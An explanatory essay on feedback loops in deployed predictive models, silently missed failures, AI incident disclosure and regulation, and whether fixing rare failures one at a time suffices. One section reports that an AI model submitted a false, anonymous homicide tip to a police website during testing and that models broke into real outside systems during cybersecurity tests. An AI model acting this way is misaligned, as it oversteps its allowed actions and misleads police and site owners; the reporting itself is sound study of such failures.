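In a hypothetical example, suppose that 30% of certain hospital patients would develop dangerously low blood pressure if staff received no warning, and that each percentage point of predicted risk leads staff to take precautions that lower the true rate by half a point. A model that predicts 30% brings the rate down to 15%. After retraining on those outcomes, it predicts 15%, so staff do less and the rate rises to 22.5%. With further retraining, the model predicts 22.5%, then 18.75%, and eventually settles at 20%, where the prediction is correct. But if each point of predicted risk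 lowered the rate by 1.5 points, the model would alternate indefinitely between predicting 30% and 0%, and be wrong every time.

In the general theorem, ε measures how strongly the data respond to a change in the model, β how strongly the gradient of the loss responds to a change in the data, and γ how sharply the loss curves around its minimum. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most εβ/γ, so retraining converges if this ratio is below 1. With squared error, the ratio is 0.5 in the first hospital example and 1.5 in the second.

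A stable model does not always have the lowest error. When the model in the hospital example predicts a 20% risk, its average squared error is 0.16. If it exaggerated the risk to 27.5%, staff would do more, the true rate would fall to about 16%, and the error would fall to about 0.149, because rarer emergencies are easier to predict. In this case, the lower error happens to go with healthier patients. But a model could also lower its error by making bad outcomes more certain, and the formula for performative risk does not penalise this.

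### Patrols that find crime where they are sent

Predictive policing systems use past crime records to decide where to send patrols. Police discover some crimes only where they patrol, so the records depend partly on earlier predictions. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2018) models this with an urn of coloured balls, one colour for each district. Each day the police draw a ball, patrol the matching district, and add another ball of that colour if they discover a crime.

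A simplified version with two districts shows the result. Suppose a day's patrol discovers a crime 6% of the time in district A and 5% of the time in district B, and that the police divide each month's patrols according to the crimes discovered in the month before. If A gets a share s of the patrols, its share of discoveries is

6s / [6s + 5(1 − s)]

If the patrols are split equally at first, A gets 54.5% of them in the second month, which matches the real difference in crime. In the third month it gets 59%, because the extra patrols have found extra crime. The ratio of A's share to the rest is multiplied by 1.2 every month. A gets 86% of the patrols after ten months and more than 97% after twenty, although it has only slightly more crime.

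The police could correct this by dividing each district's discoveries by its share of patrols. The ratio between the districts would then be 6 to 5 on average, however the patrols were divided. Wei notes that this is importance sampling again, and it fails for the same reason as before if a district gets no patrols. Residents' crime reports also weaken the loop because they don't depend on where patrols go, but Ensign and colleagues found that they can't remove it entirely.

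### Medical predictions that come true

A feedback loop like the one that distorts crime records through police patrols can cause deaths in medicine. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, illustrate this with ECMO, a treatment in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. Suppose a hospital offers ECMO only to patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. A model trained on past records predicts a 9% chance for patients with severe lung failure who have had a stem-cell transplant, so none of them get ECMO, and they die. When the hospital retrains the model, the prediction falls to 0%. If ECMO improved enough to save many of these patients, the hospital's data would not show it.

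A prediction that influences treatment can prevent learning even when it doesn't change the outcome. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* (2024) distinguishes predictions that alter the outcome from those that alter only how it comes about. If doctors withdraw treatment from a patient who would have died anyway, the prediction was right, but the death is not evidence that it was right. No one can observe what would have happened with continued treatment, just as a lender can't observe whether a refused applicant would have repaid.

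Monitoring a model's accuracy may not reveal the harm. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of radiotherapy for patients near the end of life. A hospital that wants to treat fewer of them reserves the therapy for those with the longest predicted survival. The model correctly predicts that patients with fast-growing tumours will die sooner. But these tumours also respond better to radiation, so the new policy withholds radiotherapy from patients who would benefit from it.

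In an invented example, half of the patients have slow-growing tumours, and 60% of them survive for six months with or without treatment. In the other half, 40% survive with treatment and 20% without it. Before the model is used, everyone gets the treatment and overall survival is 50%. Afterwards, the second group no longer gets it and overall survival falls to 40%. Yet the model looks better on the usual measure of accuracy, the AUC, which rises from 0.60 to 0.71 (counting ties as half) because the patients it ranked lowest now do even worse.

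Conversely, a helpful model can appear less accurate once doctors act on its predictions. Suppose half of a group have a 40% risk of a heart attack and half have a 10% risk, and that a preventive drug cuts the 40% risk to 15%. If doctors use a model to identify the high-risk half and give them the drug, they prevent half of all the heart attacks in the group, but the model's AUC falls from 0.70 to 0.56. A hospital that withdrew the model because of its lower AUC would be making a serious mistake.

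Van Amsterdam and colleagues work out how to interpret a change in AUC when the model sorts patients into two groups, the hospital previously treated everyone or no one, and the mix of patients stays the same:

| Patients treated under the new policy | Previous policy | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those with a good predicted outcome | Treat everyone | Harmful | Beneficial |
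| Those with a good predicted outcome | Treat no one | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Those at high risk | Treat everyone | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Those at high risk | Treat no one | Harmful | Beneficial |

A calibration check, which compares predicted probabilities with observed rates, would find a large error in the radiotherapy example, where the model predicted 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours and only 20% survived. But it would also flag the heart-attack model, which predicted 40% when the observed rate was 15%. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is calibrated both before and after deployment, either it changed nobody's treatment or the changes made no difference to the outcome, so a hospital that required calibration at both points would reject any model that improved outcomes by changing treatment.

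Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend measuring patients' outcomes directly, ideally in a trial that gives the model to some randomly chosen groups of doctors and not to others. They found that American and European regulators' guidance concentrated on predictive performance instead. Balcarcel and colleagues agree that trials are the best test, but note that these can be expensive or unethical, or take so long that the model is out of date by the end.

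Another option is to predict each patient's outcome under each possible treatment. This would have avoided the radiotherapy mistake, since the model would have predicted who benefits. The model needs data from trials, or records that include everything that influenced the doctors' choices. Without such data, it could repeat the error of the pneumonia models, which made asthma look protective because asthma patients got better care.

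*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (2026) suggests giving less weight to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced, and using cases where doctors continued treatment despite a prediction of a poor outcome. This could slow the feedback loop. But doctors probably continue treatment for patients who seem stronger than their records suggest, so these cases have selective labels too.

### Selective labels and performative effects together

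A lender's decisions change applicants' finances, and the lender sees repayment only from those it accepts. The convergence theorem for retraining assumes that developers see every outcome. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) shows what happens when they see only some outcomes.

Their first result shows that retraining can make a model worse when a lender sees outcomes only for the applicants it accepts. In their example, 90% of applicants belong to one type and 10% to another, and all of them would repay. The model has a single adjustable number θ, zero or higher, which raises the second type's score and lowers the first type's by the same amount. The lender accepts anyone whose score is at least zero. If every outcome were visible, training would set θ to zero and the lender would accept everyone. But if θ starts even slightly above zero,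 the lender rejects the first type and sees only the second type, who all repay. Retraining then raises θ to the highest value allowed, which is the farthest from the correct value of zero.

This happens without any performative effect. The example is artificial, because the model can't give both types a high score, but it still shows that the convergence theorem doesn't extend to a lender that trains only on accepted applicants.

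Their remedy keeps the rejected applicants in the training data. The lender knows their recorded facts but not whether they would repay, so it assigns each a range for the probability of repayment and trains against a worst-case loss over that range. If each retraining step then differs from the step with full information by at most κ, and the full-information steps shrink distances by a factor η (the earlier εβ/γ), the model ends up within

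κ / (1 − η)

of the stable model. With η at 0.5, that is twice the error of a single step, and with η at 0.9 it is ten times. The theorem does not guarantee that the model settles down, only that it stays within this distance. For a standard linear model, κ is proportional to the average width of the ranges, counting accepted applicants as zero, so it falls if the lender accepts more people or can narrow the ranges.

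Valdrighi and colleagues narrow the range of possible repayment rates for rejected applicants by assuming that similar applicants have similar chances of repaying. If the chance of repaying can change by at most 15 percentage points for each unit of difference between applicants, and accepted applicants of some kind repay 70% of the time, then rejected applicants one unit away would repay between 55% and 85% of the time.

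The test simulated a lending market based on American credit scores, with 100,000 applicants in each of 400 rounds. The average width of the ranges fell from 1 to about 0.08. The model came closer to the stable solution than any alternative, and its loss was close to that of a model that saw every outcome. A method that reused data from earlier rounds performed almost the same as training on accepted applicants alone, so older data did not make up for the missing labels. Another standard correction diverged, probably because it requires every applicant to have some chance of acceptance.

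The main weakness is that the figure of 0.15 came from the simulation. Errors of up to 50% in this figure barely changed the loss, but a real lender with a fixed cut-off can't learn it from accepted applicants alone. When Valdrighi and colleagues estimated it from data, they used a small group of applicants accepted at random. Even such a group might not be enough for the bank's unusual frauds, because a fraud that closely resembles honest payments breaks the assumption that similar cases carry similar risks.

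## How errors go unnoticed after deployment

The bank can get labels for payments it would have blocked by releasing a few of them at random. It also makes errors on payments it approves. Those payments should get labels without any extra step, but often they don't, and evidence of an error can be lost at several points before it reaches anyone who could fix the model.

### How a doubling of fraud disappears

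Suppose that the bank's unusual fraud doubles, from 10 to 20 cases in a month of a million payments, and that the model misses them all. Customers notice 60% of the thefts and report 80% of those they notice. Staff file half of the reports under a heading that identifies this kind of fraud. (These percentages are invented.) The number that reaches the team is

20 × 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 4.8

compared with 2.4 in a normal month. When the average is 2.4, chance alone produces five or more reports in about one month in ten, so the team has little reason to act. The reports also come late. If customers wait for a monthly statement and the bank takes a few weeks to investigate, the model will have screened another one or two million payments by then.

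The change is even harder to see in the overall fraud rate, which rises from 1,000 to 1,010 frauds per million payments. The monthly total typically varies by about 32 (the square root of 1,000) by chance, so ten more frauds would not stand out even if customers reported every one.

If the bank had all the reports and counted this kind of fraud separately, the doubling would be easy to notice. With an average of 10 reports a month, a count of 20 or more happens by chance about once in 290 months. But somebody has to know about a kind of fraud before the bank can count it. Separate counts also produce false alarms, about one every three months if the bank tracks a hundred such kinds.

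### Comparing new inputs with old ones

Because labels are slow and incomplete, many teams monitor what they have immediately, which is the model's inputs and outputs. A drift test asks whether recent inputs come from the same distribution as older ones. One common choice, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, takes a single variable, such as the payment amount, and works out what share of payments lies below each possible value in the old and new data. The test statistic D is the largest gap between the two shares. For two large samples of n payments each, the test raises an alarm at the usual 5% level if

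D > 1.36 × √(2/n)

With a million payments in each sample, the threshold is about 0.0019. Ten more unusual frauds per million can change the share of payments below any given value by at most 0.00001, about 190 times less than the threshold. The bank would need roughly 37 billion payments in each sample for a change that small to reach the threshold.

The same test can also flag a harmless change. If a football final moves 0.3% of the month's payments from the afternoon to the late evening, the gap in the hour of payment is 0.003, well above the threshold, but the model may handle those payments correctly. A drift test measures how much the inputs have changed, and accuracy can fall by much more or much less than that.

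Testing the model's outputs often works better than testing the raw inputs, because the outputs reflect the features the model uses. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton found this for image classifiers in *Failing Loudly* (2019). Testing outputs would not help the bank much here, since the model gives the unusual frauds scores like those of many honest payments.

### Estimating accuracy from confidence

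Some methods try to estimate the model's accuracy directly. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proposed one called average thresholded confidence in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. It starts with labelled test cases and finds a confidence threshold t for which

share of test cases with confidence below t = share of test cases that the model got wrong

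The estimated error rate on new, unlabelled cases is then the share with confidence below t. For example, suppose a model got 5% of its test cases wrong, and 5% of all its test cases had confidence below 0.70, so t is 0.70. If 9% of this month's cases have confidence below 0.70, the estimated error rate is 9%. The low-confidence cases don't have to be the ones the model gets wrong, as long as their share rises and falls with the error rate.

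In tests on several image and text data sets, the estimates were two to four times more accurate than those of earlier methods. The tests included artificially damaged images and new subgroups of familiar categories.

The method is much less useful when the model is confident in its mistakes. Suppose the bank's model makes ten errors in a million test payments, all on unusual frauds. The threshold must then leave ten payments below it. The model gives the unusual frauds a fraud score of around 2%, so it is 98% confident that they are honest, and the ten payments below the threshold are probably different ones. If the unusual fraud doubles, there may still be only ten payments below the threshold, and the method would estimate ten errors when the model makes twenty.

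### Two worlds with the same inputs

No better formula can remove this difficulty completely. Suppose the bank approves 1,000 payments from a new type of phone. Either all of them are honest or 40 are fraudulent, but every amount, hour, account and model score is the same in both cases. A method that uses only this information has to give the same estimate in both. As with Srivastava's two cars that differ only in snow, the bank's best estimate is halfway between the two, an error rate of 2%, which is wrong by two percentage points in either case. Garg and colleagues prove a related result, that estimating accuracy without labels is as hard as finding the best possible predictor, so every such method depends on assumptions about how the data have changed.

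People usually assume covariate shift, meaning that only the mix of inputs has changed. If the old data also cover all the new kinds of input, the bank can reweight its old labelled payments to resemble the new ones. A thief who learns to imitate honest payments breaks this assumption, because the same inputs now have a different risk of fraud.

Labelling even a few cases can answer questions that unlabelled data can't. If a model's error rate has risen to 9%, checking 400 randomly chosen cases would estimate it to within about three percentage points. It is often practical to do this every month. But a random check of 400 payments would almost never include one of the unusual frauds.

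Newer methods detect harmful shifts better but still depend on assumptions. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) compares a deployed model with other models that fit the training data about equally well. The system raises an alarm if these models disagree with the deployed one much more on new data than on held-out old data. On standard benchmarks and a large hospital data set, it raised few false alarms for harmless shifts, which is an advantage over a plain drift test. However, the models may all classify an unusual fraud as honest because they learned from the same examples.

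*Evaluation Blindness* summarises a 2026 study by Pandey of seven ways in which AI agents fail in production. No standard metric detected more than two of the seven. In one case, accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 over five checks while the diversity of the outputs fell by a factor of 6.5.

### The Epic sepsis model

In hospitals, doctors' diagnoses eventually provide the labels, but someone still has to compare them with the model's predictions. Epic, a large American supplier of health-record software, sold a model that calculated each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals used it before independent researchers published a large test of it.

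In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model retrospectively on 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine between December 2018 and October 2019. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of those stays, or about 7%. The researchers defined sepsis by public-health surveillance criteria or by a diagnosis code together with clinical signs. They used only the model's scores from before sepsis began.

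The model's AUC was 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 in Epic's own documents. A score of 6, within the range that Epic recommended for alerts, gave these results:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 |

The model missed 67% of sepsis cases, yet it would have raised an alert in 18% of all stays. Only about one alert in eight was for a patient who developed sepsis. The model also added little to what doctors already knew. It identified 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, or 7% of all sepsis cases.

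Much of this would have been hard to see from accuracy alone. At this cut-off, the model classified about 80% of stays correctly, but a model that never raised an alert would have classified 93% correctly. Individual doctors would not easily have noticed the problem either. A doctor who recognises sepsis without an alert treats the patient and has no particular reason to report the missing alert, while a false alert looks like a minor nuisance.

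Epic objected that the study left out the tuning hospitals are supposed to do before using the model. That is a fair point about the choice of cut-off, but changing the cut-off can't raise the AUC. In October 2022 the news site STAT reported that Epic had overhauled the model. The company changed its definition of when sepsis begins and recommended that hospitals train the new version on their own patients' data.

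A later Michigan study, *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024), helps explain how the original model could have looked better than it was. On predictions made before doctors showed signs of suspecting sepsis, such as ordering a blood culture, the model did about as well as chance. Some of its apparent skill had come from the doctors' own suspicions, which were visible in the records. A hospital that measured accuracy over the whole stay would have given the model credit for those suspicions.

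### When every measure looks normal

*Evaluation Blindness*, by the independent researcher Priyanka Bajaj, tries to define this kind of failure in general. Suppose a team has several measures M₁, M₂ and so on, each with a normal range. A failing system is in a state of evaluation blindness if every measure stays within its normal range:

detectable = 1 if at least one Mᵢ is outside its normal range, and 0 otherwise

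Bajaj distinguishes two forms of blindness. It is incidental if the available data could reveal the failure but nobody has set up the right measure, and structural if no calculation on that data could reveal it. The bank's blindness is incidental if customers report the unusual frauds but its dashboard shows only the overall rate. If customers overlook the frauds, the blindness is structural, because the records look the same as they would if the payments were honest. A better dashboard would fix the first problem, but the second requires new information, which the bank could get by phoning a sample of customers.

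The paper also classifies 36 public incidents and labels 19 of them (53%) as silent, meaning that no alert fired and someone found the failure through an audit, a manual review or a complaint. In one example, GPT-4's behaviour changed in March 2023, and developers reported the change on forums about a week after it began. None of the four infrastructure failures, such as crashes and slow responses, was silent.

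The 53% figure is uncertain because it comes from only 36 incidents, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 37% to 68%. Five of the 19 silent incidents are failures of the evaluation system itself, which the paper treats as silent by definition. Without that class, the share is 14 of 31, or 45%. The incidents also include the British Post Office's Horizon scandal, which involved conventional accounting software rather than machine learning.

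Bajaj labelled the incidents alone. A second rater, Pandey, then classified 20 of them using only the class definitions and agreed with Bajaj on all of them, but the paper reports no second rating of whether an incident was silent. Bajaj discloses that the paper cites Pandey's own study. Fourteen of the 50 incidents are composites that Bajaj constructed. The paper excludes them from the 53%, though its abstract describes all 50 as real.

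The true share of silent failures could be higher or lower than in this sample because of how the incidents were selected. The incidents come from court records, regulators, company reports and the press, which tend to cover serious harm. These sources rarely include routine failures that an alert caught within minutes, so silent failures may be over-represented. They also can't include failures that nobody has found, which would have the opposite effect.

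The paper proposes managing failures with a budget of severity-weighted failures per 1,000 requests, with a limit of 1 for decisions such as lending and 5 for customer service. This could help a team agree in advance on what it will tolerate. However, the formula counts only failures that someone has observed, so a system that fails silently would appear well within its budget.

### Incidents that companies do not report

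Sometimes an error becomes public but doesn't appear where an investor or regulator might look for it. *The AI incident disclosure shadow* (Chincholikar and Chawla, 2026) matched 307 incidents from 2019 to 2026 to 21 companies listed in the United States. The incidents came from the AI Incident Database, a public collection based on media reports. For each incident, the study searched the company's annual, quarterly and current reports to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) over the following 12 months.

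| Strongest disclosure found | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The incident itself | 4 | 1.3% |
| Only a legal consequence, such as a lawsuit | 3 | 1.0% |
| Only general language about the technology or type of harm | 278 | 90.6% |
| Nothing related | 22 | 7.2% |

In 194 of the 278 cases, the general language covered either the technology or the kind of harm involved, but not both. It covered both in the other 84. The few specific disclosures mostly concerned incidents with large costs or formal legal consequences, including losses of about $304 million at the property company Zillow and $478 million at Cruise, General Motors' driverless-car business.

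The search seems to have been reasonably thorough. Chincholikar and Chawla read every relevant filing for 40 incidents where they had found no substantive disclosure, and again found none. That result is statistically consistent with a miss rate of up to about 7%. Even at that rate, roughly nine in ten of the incidents would have no disclosure beyond general language.

But this is poor evidence that companies hid anything. American securities law requires companies to disclose what matters to a reasonable investor, and most of these incidents were probably too small to matter for a company the size of Alphabet or Meta, which together account for more than half of the sample. The database also includes only incidents that attracted press coverage, so the study can't measure how many errors stayed inside a company. The study does show that nobody could reconstruct the public record of AI failures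 from securities filings.

*Whose Risks Count?* (2026) applies a looser standard, counting a match if a company's filings mentioned the same type of risk before or after an incident. By that standard, 42% of incidents had no matching disclosure. The share fell to 26% when any mention of harm from AI counted. Almost half of the valid matches depended on a sentence about the company's AI as a whole, which would not help an engineer identify what to fix.

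Other industries have reporting systems for learning from failures. Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025) notes that American agencies already track aviation incidents and medical-device failures. The Future Society, an AI governance nonprofit, has called for a national database of AI incidents, and several research groups have supported the idea.

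### How Anthropic found a false police tip

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website during an automated test that involved randomly selected web pages. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that the model left the optional name and contact fields blank, so the tip did not identify its source.

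Anthropic's Claude submitted a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website, and the police did not know about it until Anthropic told them (Los Angeles Times, *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website*, 2026). They then found it in the website's records, which had marked it as spam. The tip never reached investigators, which limited the harm but also removed the most likely source of a complaint.

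Anthropic discovered its model's false homicide tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, and informed the police nine days later, on 7 October, according to the police statement reported in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*. The police called the two-month delay "unacceptable". Anthropic did not know about the tip for the first 72 days, so a faster reporting procedure alone would have shortened the 81-day delay only slightly.

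Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a first scan of about 141,000 transcripts, the records of what its models did, from cybersecurity tests. The company found three cases of models breaking into real outside systems, but it overlooked a set of transcripts in which the models also had internet access. It noticed the gap in August while gathering transcripts for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and then found a fourth case, from January.

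Anthropic next searched about 481 million transcripts in two stages. The first stage selected 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those in the second. The scan found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

The scan found all four incidents, which is encouraging but limited evidence of how much it would miss. A scan that caught only 47% of such incidents would still have about a 5% chance of catching all four. The scan also looked for serious intrusions, which are a different kind of error from an invented tip on a public form. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic restricts Claude AI internet access after bypassing safeguards* reports that a later review went beyond cybersecurity tests.

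On 9 October, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which groups its models' unintended actions on real websites into four categories. By then it had briefed the White House and notified each government agency involved. The report does not name the affected organisations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Leaving out the names protects them but makes it harder for outsiders to check the company's judgement that the cases had minimal impact. Anthropic plans to disclose further cases as it reviews more transcripts.

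### What the law requires

Article 72 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring, to have a documented plan for monitoring them after sale, in proportion to their risks. A provider is the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name. It must actively and systematically collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's lifetime, and use this to check that the system still complies with the Act. Article 72 doesn't specify an error measure or a way to obtain missing labels, so tracking only average performance might satisfy the wording while hiding rare failures.

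Article 73 adds a duty to report serious incidents, normally within 15 days of becoming aware of them and sooner for deaths and some other cases. The false tip in Philadelphia would probably not be serious enough to qualify. Even if it were, the deadline would have started only when Anthropic discovered the tip, so it would not have covered the 72 days before that.

Under the Act's original timetable, these duties were due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 and to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, a year later. The European Commission proposed a postponement in November 2025, and in May 2026 negotiators for the Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed to move these dates to December 2027 and August 2028. Article 72 therefore probably does not bind most providers yet.

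American rules for medical devices are older and already in force. A manufacturer must tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) within 30 days of learning that its device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury, or has malfunctioned in a way that would be likely to do so if it happened again. Some urgent cases have a deadline of five working days. Hospitals must report such deaths to both the FDA and the manufacturer, and serious injuries to the manufacturer, within ten working days.

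These rules work best for visible faults, such as a pump that stops. If a sepsis model raises no alert and the patient dies, the death looks like a result of the infection, and the hospital may never suspect the software. The FDA can order extra surveillance of particular devices, but no general FDA rule requires manufacturers to measure an AI model's accuracy continuously. The agency's draft guidance of January 2025 recommends plans for monitoring performance but is not binding. In September 2025 the agency was still asking the public how best to measure the performance of such devices in real use.

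In practice, these rules do not cover all medical software. Hundreds of hospitals adopted Epic's sepsis model, which had no FDA clearance, and the agency did not authorise an AI tool for sepsis until 2024.

For AI outside regulated products, the duty to tell those affected is newer and less detailed. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* that, on the day of Anthropic's October report, American officials said they were now requiring AI companies to notify affected parties of security incidents involving their models. Like the European and medical rules, this requirement depends on the company finding the incident first.

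## Whether fixing failures as they appear is enough

A company that finds a failure can usually fix it. The bank could add a rule to catch the unusual fraud, and a robotaxi company can update every car it owns within days. If each fix works, failures should become rarer as the system handles more cases. People who work on AI safety disagree about how rare failures would become and how long that would take.

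### The case against fixing one problem at a time

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argues in *What's Hard About Long Tails?* that fixing failures as they appear can't deal with a long tail. Rare failures differ in kind, so a fix for one leaves the others in place.

Wentworth's first example is a fire insurance company with revenue of $2.5 million a month. It pays around $5 million in claims once a year, $25 million once a decade, and in general around $N million once every N^1.5 months. After every big fire, it finds a way to prevent that sort of fire in future. Within a few decades it has eliminated 95% of fires, but Wentworth puts its expected profit at minus infinity both before and after the prevention work. The largest fires have other causes, and they account for nearly all of the expected loss. The company also no longer sees the smaller fires that might have served as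 a warning.

The infinite loss doesn't follow from these numbers on their most natural reading. If claims of at least $N million come once every N^1.5 months, starting at $1 million, the average in millions of dollars is

1 + ∫ N^(−1.5) dN, from N = 1 to infinity, = 1 + 2 = 3

The company would lose half a million dollars a month on average, which is bad but finite. For the average to be infinite, very large claims would have to be more common, such as a claim of at least $N million every N months. Commenters also pointed out that an insurer's losses have a limit. One suggested the worst case would be every insured building burning down, at a cost of perhaps $10 billion, about once in 83,000 years.

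Wentworth agreed that most losses have a limit. The argument then depends on how often unrelated rare failures happen in total, rather than how bad the worst one is. Suppose a self-driving car has 100 subsystems, and any six can interact in a new way to cause a problem. Wentworth counted 100⁶, or a trillion, places where a problem could occur. (Ignoring order and repeats, there are about 1.2 billion sets of six, which is still far too many to fix one by one.) If 30% of the car's problems are like this, engineers could spend millions of hours on them with almost no effect.

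A single failure can also be so damaging that learning from it comes too late. In August 2012, someone at the trading firm Knight Capital accidentally connected the real market to a component that generated random test orders. Knight fixed the problem in about 45 minutes, but by then the losses had ruined the firm.

### Usefulness, generalisation and other replies

One commenter objected that possible failures can be numerous without being likely. The commenter argued that a car that is safe on 99% of trips fails for simpler reasons, such as mistaking a woman holding a bicycle for a woman riding one. Wentworth replied that engineers who still have such problems have not yet reached the long tail of rare cases.

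Another commenter pointed out that the big technology companies write software full of bugs, fix them as they turn up, and create enormous value. Wentworth agreed, but said this works only because their software does not need to be very reliable. He argued that if one in a hundred of those bugs had killed somebody, the companies would have gone out of business years ago.

The same commenter suggested that a product's usefulness depends on whether its failure rate is below a threshold. At a failure rate of 0.1%, a product might win 1% of its potential market, at 0.01% half of it, and at 0.001% nearly all of it. On this view, fixing problems as they appear is good enough if it brings the failure rate below the threshold, which varies by use. Wentworth accepted this description.

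The commenter also argued that a system that generalises well would handle many rare cases it had never seen. People can often do an unfamiliar task after a short explanation, because they already know a lot about the world. Wentworth thought this might well be enough in practice. But a system could predict the world very accurately and still misunderstand what people wanted from it in unusual cases.

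### How quickly the failure rate falls

A simple model shows what the two sides disagree about. Suppose that kind of failure i has a probability of pᵢ per trip, and that engineers notice and permanently fix each kind the first time it occurs. The chance that a kind has not occurred in n trips is (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ, so the expected failure rate after n trips is

p₁(1 − p₁)ⁿ + p₂(1 − p₂)ⁿ + p₃(1 − p₃)ⁿ + …

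In an invented example, a system has 10 common kinds of failure, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening on any given trip, 1,000 rare kinds at 1 in 10 million each, and 100,000 very rare kinds at 1 in a billion each. The table gives the expected failures per million trips.

| Trips so far | From common kinds | From rare kinds | From very rare kinds | Total | Kinds fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
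| 0 | 1,000 | 100 | 100 | 1,200 | 0 |
| 10,000 | 368 | 100 | 100 | 568 | 8 |
| 1 million | 0 | 90 | 100 | 190 | 205 |
| 10 million | 0 | 37 | 99 | 136 | 1,640 |
| 100 million | 0 | 0 | 90 | 90 | 10,500 |
| 1 billion | 0 | 0 | 37 | 37 | 64,200 |

The failure rate falls from 0.0012 to about 0.00019 in the first million trips, almost entirely because engineers fix the ten common kinds of failure. Over the next 99 million trips, more than 10,000 further fixes only halve the rate, to about 0.00009. Each fix to a very rare kind of failure lowers the rate by one in a billion.

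Whether fixing failures as they appear is enough depends heavily on how low the failure rate must be. In the example, the rate falls to 0.01% after about 34 million trips and to 0.001% after about 2.3 billion. The commenter imagined a product winning half its market at 0.01%. A service with a million trips a week would reach that rate in 34 weeks, but would take 44 years to reach 0.001%.

The formula also gives an upper limit. A kind adds most to the remaining failure rate if its probability is close to 1/n, because engineers have probably fixed the commoner kinds already, and each rarer kind adds very little. At that probability it adds about 0.37/n. If there are K kinds in total, the remaining rate can't be higher than about

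0.37 × K / n

With the 101,010 kinds in the example, the upper limit on the remaining rate after 100 million trips is 0.00037, about four times the actual rate. With 1.2 billion kinds, the limit is above 1 and therefore uninformative. But having many kinds doesn't make the remaining rate high. If those 1.2 billion kinds had a combined probability of one in a million, they would hardly matter, as Wentworth's first critic said.

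The model's assumption that engineers notice every failure and that every fix works is optimistic. If only a share s of failures leads to a working fix, the term for each kind becomes p(1 − sp)ⁿ, which is about the same as with perfect fixes after s × n trips. In the earlier bank example, only 24% of the unusual frauds reached the team in a usable form. Even if every fix worked, the bank would need about four times as many payments to make the same progress as it would if all of those frauds had reached the team in a usable form.

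### Estimating the failures nobody has seen

In practice nobody has a list of the kinds of failure, let alone their probabilities. The Good–Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, does not need one:

chance that the next trip brings an unseen kind ≈ (number of kinds seen exactly once) / n

This estimate works because a kind with probability p has a chance of n × p × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ of occurring exactly once in n trips. Adding up these chances for all kinds and dividing by n gives the formula for the failure rate remaining after n − 1 trips, which is almost the same as after n. In the example, about 190 kinds would occur exactly once in a million trips, which gives an estimate of 190 in a million. That count would typically vary by about 14 by chance.

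A company that fixes each failure immediately can't use its failure log for this, because no kind of failure appears in the log twice. It has to count how often each situation came up, including on trips where the fix worked. In *A Unified Framework for Probability Estimation of Data-Dependent Events*, Feldman, Kale and colleagues (2026) study a closely related problem, in which a base model has a list of memorised exceptions, much like a product with patches. The combined model's error rate on its own records is always zero, because every recorded error is on the list. Their estimate is the number of recorded cases that occur only once and that the base model gets wrong, divided by the total number of cases.

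The estimate is provably accurate if the base model comes from a simple enough family for the amount of data. It can fail if the base model depends too closely on the same records, which is a serious concern when a large network is tested on the trips it was trained on. Like the original Good–Turing estimate, it also assumes that future cases come from the same distribution as past ones, so a count based on city streets would not estimate the unseen failures on freeways.

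### When one fix removes many failures

In the example, each fix removes one kind of failure. Suppose instead that the very rare kinds come in families of ten, and a fix for one member removes the whole family. Each family causes a failure once in 100 million trips on average, so engineers find it ten times sooner. After 100 million trips, the system fails about 37 times per million trips instead of 90. With families of 100, it fails about 0.009 times per million trips, or 10,000 times less often than with separate fixes.

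Wentworth and the commenters disagree mainly about whether fixing failures as they appear is enough. If each fix handles only one combination of subsystems, progress on rare cases is very slow, but if a retrained model learns something general from each failure, progress can be fast. Wentworth notes that people have simple backup rules, such as not hitting things, that don't depend on recognising exactly what is ahead. Such a rule covers a very large family of unusual cases.

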